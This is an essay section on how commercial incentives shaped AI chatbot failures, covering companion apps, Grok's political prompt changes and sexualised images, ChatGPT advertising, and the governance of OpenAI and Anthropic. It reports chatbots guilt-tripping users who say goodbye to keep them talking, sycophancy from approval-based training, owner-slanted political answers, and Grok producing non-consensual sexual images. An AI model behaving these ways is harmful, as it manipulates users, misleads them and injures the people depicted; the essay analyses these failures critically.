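Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Their developers have a strong interest in long conversations, which are not always good for the user. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how these chatbots respond when people say goodbye. Five of the six apps they studied used tactics such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, and more than a third of farewells received such a reply. In experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the pushier replies made them more inclined to give up the app. A developer that judged the tactic only by the length of conversations would therefore overlook the risk of losing customers.

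The most serious cases involve young people. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the lawsuits. The settlements did not resolve whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

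Legislators acted more slowly than OpenAI had in April 2025, but their rules apply to many companies. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot providers to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Providers must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is a machine. Users can sue over violations. A rule for all providers matters because if one app turns a teenager away, the teenager can download another. The law is a common rule in Gan's sense, though for a much smaller danger.

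These cases are weak evidence of how often companions harm people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT harmed them, or how many were already lonely.

### Interventions in Grok's political answers

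Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, directed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

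That May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. In July, after Musk had complained about Grok's political answers, xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. The company apologised and said its instructions had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

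These episodes could reflect carelessness. An analysis that *The New York Times* published in September 2025 is better evidence of an owner's influence. Its reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third. In one exchange, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok gave low fertility as its answer instead.

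An owner's influence over a model's political answers conflicts with users' interests when people come for information and receive the owner's opinion without knowing it. Influence alone doesn't create this conflict, because every developer has some, even if only through its choice of raters. Some users may also have wanted a more right-wing chatbot. But a few lines of instructions gave Musk only imprecise control, moving some answers the wrong way and producing others that embarrassed him.

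Users exposed these changes because they could see Grok's replies and sometimes its prompt. Publishing prompts makes such changes easier to detect, but it does not reveal preferences that a developer trains into the model. Large customers did not necessarily object. On 14 July, less than a week after the posts about Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It awarded similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had probably prepared them all before the incident.

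### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan and cheapest paid plan. The test began on 9 February. OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, and show no ads to people under 18 or next to topics such as health and politics.

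Advertising can serve both owners and users by funding access for the majority of ChatGPT users, who pay nothing. But someone who asks which mattress to buy wants the best one, while a company that sells advertising also earns money from mattress manufacturers. Even if ads never affect an individual answer, a developer that earns more from longer visits has a reason to train its models to prolong them, as Mark Zuckerberg did with Facebook.

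Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the test began. She argued in *The New York Times* that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationships because they believed it had no ulterior motive, and that the company was creating an incentive to override its own rules. Her resignation drew attention to the issue but did not stop the test.

Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the idea of ads in chatbots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the commercials dishonest. Anthropic's promise gives users who dislike ads an alternative, and gives OpenAI a reason to keep its own promises about ads. But Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up much less revenue by refusing ads than OpenAI would have. It also left open the possibility of changing its policy, and said it would explain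 why if it did.

Advertising differs from the other cases because the main harm is still a prediction. Researchers could test OpenAI's promise to keep answers separate from ads by asking the same shopping questions on accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommended brands. This would detect direct bias towards advertisers but not a gradual change that affected every account, because all plans use models from the same developer.

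### Sexualised images of real people

xAI and the users of Grok's image editor wanted compatible things, but the result harmed other people. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools for generating and editing images. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and people rushed to request similar edits of photos of women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

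They estimated that at least 41% of these, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. It had examined a random sample of 20,000 images, classified 65% as sexualised and found 101 that showed children. Sampling error alone means the figure for children could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, so some of the 23,000 may have been legal.

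X probably benefited at first. Its head of product announced on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Virginia and Oregon, which sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, allege that this was a business strategy. According to Head Topics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia claims that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards "to push its lagging product", while most major developers blocked such images. The company blames "bad actors" for misusing its tools and says it acted promptly to tighten its protections. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims.

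*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. None of the three annual reports X had submitted assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

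Public outrage and pressure from regulators led to the first restrictions. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to respond. On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images but, in Virginia's view, also made them profitable. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and by 15 January X had barred its Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok.

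The restrictions were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found a week later that people could still make sexual images privately on Grok's app and website. In February, Reuters got Grok to produce sexualised images even after telling it that the subjects had not consented, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images* in Tom's Guide.

Legal decisions have taken much longer. By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. Through informal pressure, it still persuaded the company to block pornographic image generation on Grok for people with British internet addresses, and to stop companions such as "Ani" from having sexually explicit conversations with them. The law may not have required the company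 to make these changes.

The European Union's investigation was also still open in early December. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines ever imposed under the Digital Services Act. One was a €120 million fine on X, imposed before the flood of images.

An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. Developers may sell image generators in the EU only if the generators have adequate safeguards against this use, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and people can enforce the ban in court themselves (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators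 don't enforce the ones they already have.

Governments disagree about who is responsible. The US Justice Department argued in August that only the users are to blame, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*. Users chose to make the requests, but Grok generated the images and posted them publicly from its own account, and X cut their number within days once it decided to. A developer that can prevent so much harm so easily bears some of the responsibility. The case is also one of the easier ones for Korinek and Balwit's test of social alignment, because hardly anyone defends sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

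### What corrected these failures

| Case | Who stood to gain | Who bore the cost | What brought a correction | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Users | Complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring | 5 days |
| Teenagers on Character.AI | The company | Young users and their families | Lawsuits, press coverage and political pressure | 13 months after the Setzer lawsuit |
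| Grok's political instructions | Musk | Users | Users who publicised the prompts and replies | Hours to days |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI and users of free plans | Possibly the same users | No reversal, but OpenAI set limits in advance | None so far |
| Grok's sexualised images | X, xAI and users who wanted the images | The people depicted | Public outrage and regulators | 8 days to a partial limit, 15 to a ban on X |

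Companies acted fastest when the failure was visible to anyone and easy to undo. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and xAI could delete a line from a prompt. Character.AI had to give up part of its audience, and did so only after a year of lawsuits. Press exposure was important in nearly every case, but it works only while journalists stay interested, as Grok's remaining loopholes in February show.

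None of the four corrections clearly resulted from customers leaving, and the risk of losing them has not stopped the advertising. The closest case followed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. Within a day or so, Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and OpenAI soon tightened its terms. Download rankings don't show how many people gave up ChatGPT, and OpenAI's employees were also protesting. Still, customers had a good alternative and an issue that was easy to understand. Many of the women in Grok's pictures could not apply pressure by leaving, because they had never been Grok's customers.

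Courts and legislators can protect people who are neither owners nor users, and their rules can bind every developer. But they take months or years to act, and a product can change several times before a judgment. In the Grok case, the possibility of a fine seems to have had more effect so far than any actual fine.

Competition helped when rivals offered something recognisably different. Anthropic's promise gave users an alternative to advertising, and other developers' safeguards gave Virginia a standard against which to judge Grok. Competition made matters worse when a company could catch up by offering what others refused to offer. If Virginia is right, xAI removed safeguards because Grok was behind. There is no good evidence on whether competition helped or hurt in the case of GPT-4o, since OpenAI would have had reason to train on users' ratings even without rivals.

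Cases like these show that a mechanism exists. The events of April 2025, for example, showed that training on approval can make a commercial chatbot more sycophantic. But such cases can't show how common these failures are, because people notice some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose developers make 10 glaring mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and the public discovers 90% of the glaring ones and 5% of the subtle ones. The public record would then contain nine glaring mistakes and five subtle ones, although subtle mistakes were ten times as common. Corrections would also look faster than they are, since mistakes that nobody finds go uncorrected. The record also omits cases in which competition improved a product without attracting attention.

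### Foundations, trusts and public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic both anticipated conflicts between profit and the public interest and adopted unusual forms of ownership. Each is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under Delaware law, directors may sacrifice some profit for this balance, but they face little pressure to do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so a woman whose picture a chatbot had altered could not sue the chatbot's maker under this law. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

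A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions.

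The foundation owes much of this power to public officials. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned the plan in May 2025, after former employees and others objected and after it held discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both are elected and have authority over charities, so they could press for the public's interest in a way that customers and shareholders could not.

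Competition can also defeat a governing body that has full legal power, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman because, it said, he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees may have been right about Altman, and the board explained itself badly. But the case shows that staff protest, which can restrain an owner, can also overrule the people who were supposed to do so. Any body that governs a frontier developer faces this difficulty, because the developer's staff can take their knowledge to a rival that wants them.

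Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors, and its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026. It does not run the company or approve individual models. Anthropic consults the trust on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them. In February, neither body prevented the company from weakening its promise to pause, though they may have agreed with management's reasoning. Outsiders can't tell whether the trust has ever changed a decision, because it publishes little about its work.

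Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who act foolishly, but it also means that investors could remove the restraint. The trustees choose their own successors, and neither users nor the public have a vote. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator if no democratic process can correct the mistake. Their warning applies to well-meaning trustees as much as to an owner like Musk.

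Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gives managers a daily measure of what investors think, and employees who own shares see their wealth shrink whenever the price falls. But a listed company also has to disclose material risks, so outsiders learn more about it, and its shareholders can more easily sue over its public benefit obligations. Shareholders in a private Delaware company need to hold at least 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, which would cost $40 billion in a company worth $2 trillion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth. A charity or a group of concerned employees could afford that, although a court would probably defer to directors who had made an informed decision in good faith.

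A stock market listing also changes the position of employees. In 2023, OpenAI's staff were waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Employees who can sell their shares on the open market have less to lose by objecting or resigning, and may find it easier to leave for a competitor. A listing does not necessarily give outside shareholders control. Meta has traded publicly since 2012, but Mark Zuckerberg still holds a majority of the votes.
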